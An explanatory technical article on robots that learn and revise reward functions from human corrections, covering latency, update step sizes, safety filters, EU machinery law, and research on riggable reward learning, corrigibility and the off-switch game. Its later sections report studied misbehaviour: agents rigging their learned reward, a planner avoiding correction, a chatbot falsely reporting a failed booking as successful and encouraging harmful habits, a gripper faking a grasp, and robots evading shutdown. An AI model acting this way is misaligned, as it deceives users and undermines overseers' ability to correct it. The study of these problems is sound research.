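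Delays are longer on other hardware. In *From Pixels to Actions* (2026), a robot waited 262 milliseconds for each chunk of 30 actions from a model running on an RTX 3090 graphics card, then executed the whole chunk without changing it. If such a robot performs 30 actions a second, a reward that changes just after a chunk begins can't affect its actions until the chunk ends a second later.

Many robots avoid the wait by moving while the model computes. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) explains that the new chunk of actions is then out of date when it arrives, because the model bases it on the observation at the time of the request. In the robot experiments of *When to Switch* (2026), about three of the ten actions in a chunk had expired on arrival, and the robot skipped them.

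Joining an old chunk to a new one can also cause problems. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) reports that with 100 or 200 milliseconds of added delay, methods that average overlapping chunks made the robot oscillate so strongly that its protective stop triggered. Newer methods make each chunk continue the previous one, partly to prevent sudden switches between different ways of doing the task. But a revised reward may require such a switch, from the path over the laptop to the path around it, so these methods could delay the revision's effect on the robot's motion.

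### The person is slower than the computer

The longest delay comes before the robot receives any correction. Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons measured this delay in *Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*, using eight people and a seven-jointed arm. The arm put a peg in a hole, poured foam balls from a cup, and drew and erased a square, sometimes with a deliberate error such as hitting an obstacle. Participants had seen the correct movement once and knew what kinds of error to expect. They typically intervened 2 to 4 seconds after the arm left the correct path, and somewhat sooner when the error was a safety risk.

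With a delay of 3 seconds, halving the computer's 0.14 seconds would make the whole response only about 2 per cent faster. In the cup example, the arm reaches the laptop after 0.6 seconds and finishes the carry after 2, so even a quick participant would push too late. For a person who needs 4 seconds to correct the arm before it reaches the laptop, it could move no faster than about 7 centimetres per second. In Losey and colleagues' first study, carries took 15 seconds. At that pace, the cup in the example would reach the laptop after 4.5 seconds, so their results don't show that people can correct a fast arm in time.

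A spill can leave even less time. If coffee spills when the cup is tilted 30 degrees and the wrist turns at 20 degrees per second, it starts to spill after 1.5 seconds.

The 2-to-4-second figure is a rough guide. Some errors may not have been visible as soon as the path changed, and a person who sees a laptop in the way can push before the cup reaches it. Participants also spent about as long correcting error-free runs as faulty ones, possibly because they had come to expect errors.

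Pang and colleagues turned the delay into information. If people react late, the robot's movement just before the push was probably part of the problem, so their method treats it as an example of what not to do. The robot's cost function compares its movement with a target map of where it should spend its time, and the map is a weighted average of examples:

$$\phi = \sum_j w_j c_j$$

Here *c* describes how the robot's time was distributed in one example. Good examples have positive weights *w*, and bad ones have negative weights.

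Suppose the original demonstration held the cup tilted for 40 per cent of the time and the corrected movement never did. With equal weights, the new target is a tilt for 20 per cent of the time. If the movement before the push was tilted for half of the time and gets a weight of −0.5, against 1 for each of the others, the target becomes

$$\frac{0.4 + 0 - 0.5 \times 0.5}{1 + 1 - 0.5} = 0.1,$$

or 10 per cent. One version of the method also counts the next 1.5 seconds of the abandoned plan as bad, on the assumption that the person saw where the robot was heading.

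On a cup-delivery task, five demonstrations without corrections left an average tilt of more than 20 degrees. One demonstration and four corrections reduced the tilt by more than 30 per cent when the robot used only the corrected movements, and by nearly 50 per cent when it also used the bad examples. Using bad examples can also make the robot reject good behaviour. If the error began 3 seconds before the corrective push and the robot counts the previous 5 seconds as bad, it rejects 2 seconds of good movement.

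The start of a push may also help the robot respond sooner. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, found that the start time and initial direction of a person's push improved a robot's early guess about where the person wanted the arm to go, but did little to refine the guess once the correction was complete.

### How far one push should move a weight

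In the correction update described earlier, each weight changes by a step size multiplied by the change in its feature. The table shows how three step sizes affect the laptop weight, assuming that only paths A and B are available and the length weight stays at 1. The robot takes path B when the laptop weight is above 0.5. A deliberate push removes 0.8 seconds of exposure. For the accidental bump, the robot starts with the correct weight of 1, and a knock to the arm implies 0.4 seconds more exposure.

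| Step size | Pushes needed to get from 0.2 to above 0.5 | Weight after one bump, starting from 1 | Path after the bump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 0.98 | B |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | B |
| 2 | 1 | 0.20 | A |

The middle value looks ideal only because of the size of this bump. A bump that implied 1.2 seconds of extra exposure would reduce the weight to 0.4, and the robot would cross the laptop again.

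The same trade-off applies over many corrections. Suppose each correction moves the weight a fraction *k* of the way towards the value that the push implies, and these implied values scatter around the right one with a standard deviation of σ. In the long run, the weight itself scatters with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k}{2-k}}.$$

With *k* = 0.1, the scatter is 0.23σ, but the robot needs 22 corrections to remove 90% of an initial error. With *k* = 0.5, it needs only four, but the scatter rises to 0.58σ. Above *k* = 1, each correction overshoots, and above *k* = 2, the overshoots grow without limit.

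With the Kalman filter described earlier, the step size in the one-weight example falls from 0.5 to about 0.08 after ten corrections. Smaller steps suit a preference that never changes. But if the person then replaces the laptop with an old tray and wants the short path back, the robot hardly responds unless its designers let the uncertainty grow again over time. StROL trains the update rule to tolerate noisy pushes, but it can't detect a change in preference either.

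A robot can filter out some accidental contact by ignoring light forces, as Pang and colleagues' robot did with those below 4.5 newtons. But force is an unreliable sign of intent, because their participants sometimes pushed harder on error-free runs than on runs that would have failed. People may also correct a good robot too readily. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald report that people in an earlier study by their group intervened sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent.

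Engineers can also cap how much any single push changes a weight. With a step size of 2 and a cap of 0.35, one deliberate push still raises the laptop weight from 0.2 to 0.55, enough for path B, while the bump lowers the correct weight only from 1 to 0.65. But a second bump would lower that weight to 0.3, and a person who wanted a weight of 5 would have to push 14 times.

The robot can revise its reward weights in larger steps if it asks a person to confirm the change. It can use the new weights for the rest of the carry, then show the person what will change and ask whether to keep it. The correction takes effect immediately, and if the person doesn't answer, the robot returns to the old weights next time. If a bad revision gets through, the robot should be able to restore an earlier version of the reward, including its features and any value function trained on it, although this won't undo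 physical damage such as a broken laptop.

### Limits that the reward cannot trade away

When a reward is a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one term can outweigh any finite penalty on another. Suppose the robot's penalty is 1 per metre of travel and 3 per second spent close to a person's face. A 1-metre detour that avoids half a second near the face adds 1 to the total penalty and removes 1.5, so the robot takes it. Someone who finds the robot slow then raises the weight on distance to 2. The detour now adds 2 and still removes 1.5, so the robot passes close to the face, even though nobody changed the weight on time spent there.

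Engineers therefore keep some limits outside the reward. The low-level controller can cap force and speed whatever movement the planner requests. A *safety filter* is more selective. It takes the requested command and makes the smallest change that satisfies a fixed condition, for example

$$u = \arg\min_{u'} \lVert u' - u_{\text{req}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v(u') \le \kappa\,(d - d_{\min}).$$

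Here *u*₍req₎ is the requested command, *v* is the speed at which the arm would approach the person, *d* is the current distance, *d*₍min₎ is the smallest distance allowed, and κ sets how early the arm slows down. With a minimum of 0.3 metres and κ = 2 per second, the arm may approach at 0.4 metres per second when it is 0.5 metres away, at 0.1 metres per second when it is 0.35 metres away, and not at all when it is 0.3 metres away. It can still move sideways. The condition contains no reward weights, so revising the reward cannot loosen it.

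The condition protects the person only if the minimum distance is large enough. With the camera delay of 127 milliseconds, a person who steps towards the arm at 1 metre per second is about 13 centimetres closer than the filter's measurement. The minimum has to include that error and the distance the arm needs to stop.

The filter also covers only hazards that its designers specified and the robot's sensors can measure. A filter that only limits speed near people will not stop the robot from slowly pouring coffee into a keyboard. It may treat a full cup and an empty one alike, or miss a hand behind a box. Even a correct intervention can cause harm, since sudden braking may spill a hot drink and a humanoid that freezes while walking may fall.

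If a revised reward keeps driving the arm toward the limit, the arm can get stuck there. The person may then push it to get it moving, and the robot could misread the push as another change of preference. Keeping a record of filter interventions helps because, if they become much more frequent after a revision, the robot has a reason to restore the previous weights before anyone gets hurt.

### Testing and the law

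An edited reward is untested in practice, and testing it properly takes time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot fails less than once in 100 attempts, an engineer needs about 300 attempts in a row without a failure. At 44 seconds each, the average for practice attempts in RL-100, those attempts take 3.7 hours for a single set of weights.

A manufacturer could instead approve a range of weights before the sale, but testing only the ends of the range is not enough. In the three-path example, a laptop weight of 0.2 produces path A and a weight of 1 produces path B. Neither test would reveal path C, which crosses the laptop's corner and is best only for weights between 0.3 and about 0.83.

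*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the European Union's Machinery Regulation, addresses machines whose behaviour changes after sale. It applies from 20 January 2027, replacing the 2006 directive. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that can be foreseen from the way the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve. The manufacturer also sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation.

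This allows many reward revisions. Raising the laptop weight is probably acceptable if separate force and speed limits still hold, but a revision must not be able to switch off those limits. Control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and allow it to be corrected at any time. Software-based safety systems in such machines must record data on their safety-related decisions, and this data must remain available for a year. For machines in general, logs of interventions and of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years.

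The regulation also gives manufacturers a reason to keep machine learning out of safety functions. An outside body has to take part in the assessment if a component uses machine learning to perform a safety function and its behaviour evolves. That particular requirement doesn't apply when learning affects only the choice of path and a fixed system enforces the limits.

A buyer who makes a "substantial modification" to a robot can take on the manufacturer's legal duties. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates or increases a risk, and it calls for certain new protective measures. A factory could therefore take on these duties if it revised a reward and its robots then needed new guards and a modified safety control system. A private owner who modifies a robot for personal use does not take them on. The regulation also excludes many household appliances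 and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, so it may not cover some home robots or most of the robots in the experiments described above.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moves most requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has to write these more detailed rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The general machinery rules still start in January 2027.

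The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, is less specific about learning. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published the new edition of Part 1 in February 2025. It covers safe design, risk reduction and information for use, but not consumer or service robots, or robots made before its publication. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the American standards body, notes that the safety principles can also be useful for other robots. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* lists four main changes: the inclusion of earlier guidance on robots that work beside people, two classes of robot, clearer functional-safety requirements, and cybersecurity. None specifically concerns rewards that change in use. Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine that follows a standard is legally presumed safe only if the EU has published a reference to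 that standard, and only for the requirements the standard covers.

### How long a correction lasts, and whose it is

A person who pushes the cup away from the laptop may want this only today, because the cup is unusually full, or every time they use the robot, or whenever anyone does. A single push fits all of these. The robot can keep the possibilities apart by adding up separate parts of each weight:

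$$\theta = \theta_{\text{shared}} + \theta_{\text{person}} + \theta_{\text{task}}$$

If the shared laptop weight is 0.2 and a push adds 0.4 to the task part, the robot uses a weight of 0.6 until the task ends and then returns to 0.2. After several similar corrections, the robot can ask the person whether to move the 0.4 into that person's own part.

Discarding a correction when the movement ends is the cautious default, but it works badly for fast movements. If the robot carries an object for 2 seconds and the person needs 3 seconds to react, the correction comes too late for that attempt and is useful only if the robot keeps it for the next one.

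Applying a correction too widely causes different errors. A rule learned with an open cup may not suit a closed one, and a robot that stores a weight for one person must recognise who is present. Pang and colleagues' robot could adapt to changed conditions within a task but could not transfer what it had learned to another task.

Two people may also want different things. Suppose Ana gives the laptop a weight of 1, Ben gives it 0.2, and both give path length a weight of 1. The table shows, for each person, how much worse each path is than their favourite.

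| Path | Extra cost to Ana | Extra cost to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A, over the laptop | 0.40 | 0 |
| C, over the corner | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B, around it | 0 | 0.24 |

The average weight is 0.6, which selects path C, and Ana and Ben each lose very little. Averaging works here because they differ only in degree. If Ana actually wants no drink ever to pass over her laptop, path C is unacceptable to her, and the robot should store her wish as a limit instead of a weight.

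Averaging over corrections instead of people also favours whoever uses the robot most. If nine tenths of the corrections come from Ben, the average falls to 0.28, and the robot goes straight over Ana's laptop. Giving priority to the object's owner would prevent this, as would using the highest weight anyone has set for a fragile object. But with enough users, the highest-weight rule could make the robot take long detours around almost everything.

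The Machinery Regulation requires that when a machine has several control positions, using one locks out the others, except for stop controls. A shared robot could follow the same principle by accepting corrections from one person at a time while letting anyone stop it. That would prevent two people from changing the reward weights in opposite directions during a carry, but the owners would still have to decide whose weights the robot uses for the next carry.

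## Can a robot that learns its reward in operation influence what it learns?

A robot's own movements affect which corrections it receives. If an arm carries the cup over the laptop while nobody is within reach, nobody pushes the arm away, and the laptop weight stays low. If the robot ignores this effect when planning, the missed correction is only an accident of timing. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses an agent that plans with such effects in mind. Because the agent learns its reward function while maximising its reward, it has an incentive to steer the learning towards a reward that is easy to earn.

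### A child who asks one parent

In one example, a child choosing between banking and medicine asks one parent, whose answer is final. The banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, because the example assumes the banker's reward is easier to earn. The child knows how likely each parent is to give each answer.

The value of a policy π is the reward the child expects to earn under whichever function it ends up with:

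$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R(h)$$

Here *h* is a complete history of actions and observations, *P*(*R* | *h*) is the probability that the child has learned reward function *R* after that history, and *R*(*h*) is the reward for that history under *R*. A policy can raise this sum by earning more under a given reward function, or by making the child more likely to learn one under which reward is easy to earn.

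A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's choices shift the expected learned reward, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal those facts but not change the reward. Whether the child's learning process is riggable or uninfluenceable depends on what the parents would say.

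| What the parents would say | Learned reward after asking the mother | Learned reward after asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Even chance of either | Even chance of either | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers, equally likely | Even chance of either | Even chance of either | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

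If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals the family's opinion. If the child knows that they disagree, it chooses its own reward function by choosing whom to ask, and asking the mother gives it a reward of 10 instead of 1. When all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the child's choice doesn't change the probability of learning either reward function. But in a family where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the reward function it learns still depends on whom it asks, so no fact about the family determines that function.

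A riggable process can even lead the agent to accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 and she is known to say "banker". The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get as a doctor. Yet asking the father scores better under both reward functions, with 10 instead of 9 for a banker and 1 instead of 0 for a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never accepts such a loss.

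### Playing chess to lose

Unriggability is still too weak a requirement. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so that it earns 1 if its opponent wins. Whether or not it swaps, it has a one-half chance of getting the reward function that rewards a White win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and plays to lose.

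Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds in a weaker sense. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one that has the same expected reward function after every history and predicts the same observations. This may require a larger set of possible environments and some strange reward functions. When all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, their construction gives half the banker reward plus half the doctor reward if the parents disagree. If both would say "banker", it gives 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward. Once the mother has said "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the expected reward function is the average of these two, which is the banker reward.

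This theorem doesn't help the chess player. Two processes with the same expected reward function have the same best policies, so the agent would still play to lose under the new description. To prevent the swap, the designers have to change what the agent learns.

### Asking what the reward would have been

Armstrong and colleagues propose a *counterfactual* remedy, which they explain using a reward function written on paper in an envelope. The agent can't affect what someone wrote an hour ago, but if someone will write the reward function in an hour, the agent can write its own. Under the remedy, the agent has to maximise the reward that someone *would have* written if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still put its own message in the envelope, but that message gives it no information about what the person would have written.

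To apply this more generally, the designers choose a default policy π₀ and use the reward function that the agent would have learned by following it:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h),$$

where μ is the environment. The agent's actual policy does not appear in the formula, so the agent cannot influence the result.

They tested the remedy in a small gridworld. From its starting square, the agent could go one step north for money, worth 10 to a banker, or one step south for a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The father stood one step west and the mother two steps east, and each move reduced the reward by 0.1. An agent that had asked neither parent used an equal mixture of the two reward functions. The default policy was to go to the mother, so her answer counted as correct in the scores below.

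| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent did | Ordinary agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Took the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations, equally likely | Asked the father, then followed his answer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Asked the father, then followed his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

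In the first case, the ordinary agent could predict the mother's answer but had to hear it before it could adopt the banker reward, while the counterfactual agent went straight to the money. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking, because the money was worth 5 under its mixed reward function and would have been worth nothing under the doctor reward function. It earned 4.9 by its own calculation.

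The counterfactual agent's advantage partly follows from how the researchers defined success. If the father had been the parent to trust, the agent would have followed the wrong advice whenever the parents disagreed. The remedy therefore needs a default policy that asks the right person in the right way. A home robot would also need a model of its owner good enough to predict their answer to a question it never asked.

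Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that designers would have to decide much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They also write that a process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious limit for reward revision. They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to modify.

### Would an arm avoid being pushed?

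Their definitions also apply to physical corrections, which they don't discuss. Under the 2017 correction method, a person may push the arm as it crosses the laptop, but only if it is within reach. The expected weights therefore depend on the robot's path, which makes the learning riggable. But the planner doesn't exploit this, because the method plans separately from learning. As Losey and colleagues note, it doesn't anticipate human actions.

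A planner that predicted its own weight updates could exploit them. In the cup example, path A has a cost of 1.16 before any push. If the robot updates only one weight, the push changes the weights to (1, 0.6), and each later carry along path B has a cost of 1.40. A planner that scored future carries with its future weights would keep the cost of each carry 0.24 lower by avoiding the push, perhaps by waiting until the person left the room. If the robot updates both weights, the length weight also falls, and path B has a cost of only 1.12. Provoking a push would then lower the same planner's cost by 0.04 per carry.

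These incentives arise because the planner compares scores computed with different weights. The exact version of the correction problem, which is too slow to solve on a moving arm, avoids this by scoring every path with the person's constant but hidden weights. A robot that solved it would anticipate pushes, but avoiding a push wouldn't reduce the laptop's weight in the score. This protection depends on the robot having a correct model of why people push.

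A policy trained over whole interactions could learn such a strategy without computing any weight updates. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022) describes a robot that builds towers with a partner and learns to maximise its reward over repeated interactions. Some blocks are easier for the robot to reach, and its current choices can affect which block the partner chooses next time, so it learns to guide the partner towards strategies that suit the robot. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), simulated people chose the object closest to the robot significantly more often when the robot accounted for its long-term effects on them.

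*RILI* (2022) describes a similar experiment with real people. A robot pushed blocks across a table, and each participant built towers from them over 35 interactions. Only the robot had information about which tower was wanted, so it had to influence the participants to earn a high reward.

These experiments used rewards that were fixed in advance. They support the idea that training over repeated interactions can teach a robot to influence people's behaviour, but they don't test whether the robot would influence a reward it was learning from those people. If the reward came from their corrections, such training could favour movements that prevent or provoke corrections.

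Engineers could create a similar pressure by accident. Suppose they test several versions of a robot's software and keep the one that people push least often. That version may carry cups well, or it may move too fast for anyone to intervene.

### Evidence that learners influence their feedback

No published experiment appears to have measured a robot influencing the reward it was learning. The closest robot example is in OpenAI's *learning from human preferences*, from 2017. People judged the behaviour of a robot that was supposed to grasp objects, and the robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. OpenAI addressed this by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues. Like the robots in an earlier section that exploited learned reward models, this robot earned approval without doing the task, but that doesn't show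 that it planned to change its future reward.

The best measurements of this influence come from language models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked for a booking and the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

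In another setting, users discussed harmful habits, such as substance abuse, with a chatbot therapist. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging these habits, it learned to identify those users from their background information. It encouraged their habits and gave the other users appropriate advice. A check on randomly chosen conversations could easily miss this.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried had limited success. Adding safety examples throughout training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

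The therapy conversations had only one exchange, and training made responses with good ratings more likely, so the chatbot did not need to plan how to change its users. A robot that people rate after each job might learn in the same way to wipe a spill out of sight instead of preventing it. This is an extrapolation, because the users were simulated and a robot has fewer ways to persuade people than a chatbot.

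Designers can also influence feedback deliberately. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers showed people statistics about each clip of behaviour while they chose between clips. The researchers wanted these choices to fit the learning algorithm's assumed model of human preferences more closely, so that the algorithm could infer a better reward.

### When the person's preferences change

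A person who has watched a robot carry a hundred cups over a laptop without a spill may stop worrying about the laptop. If the robot then lowers the weight its reward function gives to the laptop, it has correctly learned what the person now wants, but it also helped change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem by letting the person's reward function change in response to the AI system's actions.

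In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he values each later one at +100. If the system maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each moment, influencing him produces a net gain from the third step onwards. A shorter planning horizon would remove this incentive, but it can create others, such as an incentive to show clickbait, which can raise the reward immediately but lose the user's trust later.

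Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system and find that each can encourage undesirable influence or be too cautious to be useful. One resembles the counterfactual remedy, because it uses the preferences that the person would have had without the system. This objective gives up the chance to help the person develop better preferences, and the system can still change the person's preferences for the worse. For example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. The objective would reward the system for pushing him into that life, since he would have gone on longing for it without the system.

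The most cautious objective allows an action plan only if it does at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person might come to have. In some of the examples, doing nothing is the only option this objective allows.

### Making it worthwhile to accept a correction

Another approach is to give the robot a reason to accept corrections. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to maximise value for the person, but it is unsure how much the proposed action is worth to them.

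Suppose the robot thinks that carrying the cup straight across has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 1 to the person and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −2. Acting at once is worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person stops it only when the action would be bad, the average is 0.7. The incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\ 0),$$

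where *U* is the value of the action and π(*U*) is the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead. Here it is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse if the person always decides correctly. It is strictly better if the robot believes that the action could be either good or bad.

People make mistakes, so a very confident robot may have no reason to wait for a person's decision. If the person decides wrongly 10 per cent of the time, waiting in the example is still worth 0.57. But if the robot is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 0.97 and waiting only 0.889. Ignoring the person can be sensible, as when a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool ignores the toddler's commands, but it is dangerous if the robot's confidence is misplaced.

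*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also concludes that, when the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. A planner that treated the 2017 correction method's single estimate of the weights as certain would therefore have no reason to wait for a fallible person. But a robot that is too uncertain is inefficient because it waits for approval too often, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out.

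The off-switch game covers a single decision in which the robot can learn only from the person's use of the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, raises the more basic objection that the robot's model of the reward may be wrong. In his example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In 10 per cent of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot values the bad outcome at +54. It then takes the risky action whatever the person says, and an off switch doesn't help if the robot can ignore it. The −50 outcome occurs in 5 per cent of games and lowers the average by 2.5, which is more than the gains from the other games can offset. If the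 robot must stop when told to, regardless of its reward function, the person can achieve an average of 0.9.

A robot that must stop when told to still has a reason to avoid places where someone can stop it. *Utility indifference* is meant to remove this reason by compensating the robot for the reward it would lose. *Human Control* (2023) describes the result as an agent that pursues its normal task as if no shutdown instruction could come. The 2017 planner similarly ignores future pushes.

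Compensation could also apply to reward revisions. With ten carries left, the robot that updates one weight would receive a credit of 2.4 for accepting the push, to offset the extra 0.24 it loses on each carry. The robot that updates both weights would have 0.4 deducted, because the push makes its reward easier to earn. This deduction matters because an agent that accepts corrective feedback may have an incentive to manipulate people into changes that let it score higher, as *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) warns.

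Carey shows that simple versions of this remedy are fragile. If the credit exactly offsets the robot's loss once it is within someone's reach, even a tiny benefit from staying out of reach, such as a path behind a cupboard that is 1 centimetre shorter, can lead the robot to do so. A larger credit could make the robot seek corrections it doesn't need. If the designers keep it exactly indifferent at every moment, its reward often doesn't determine which action it should take.
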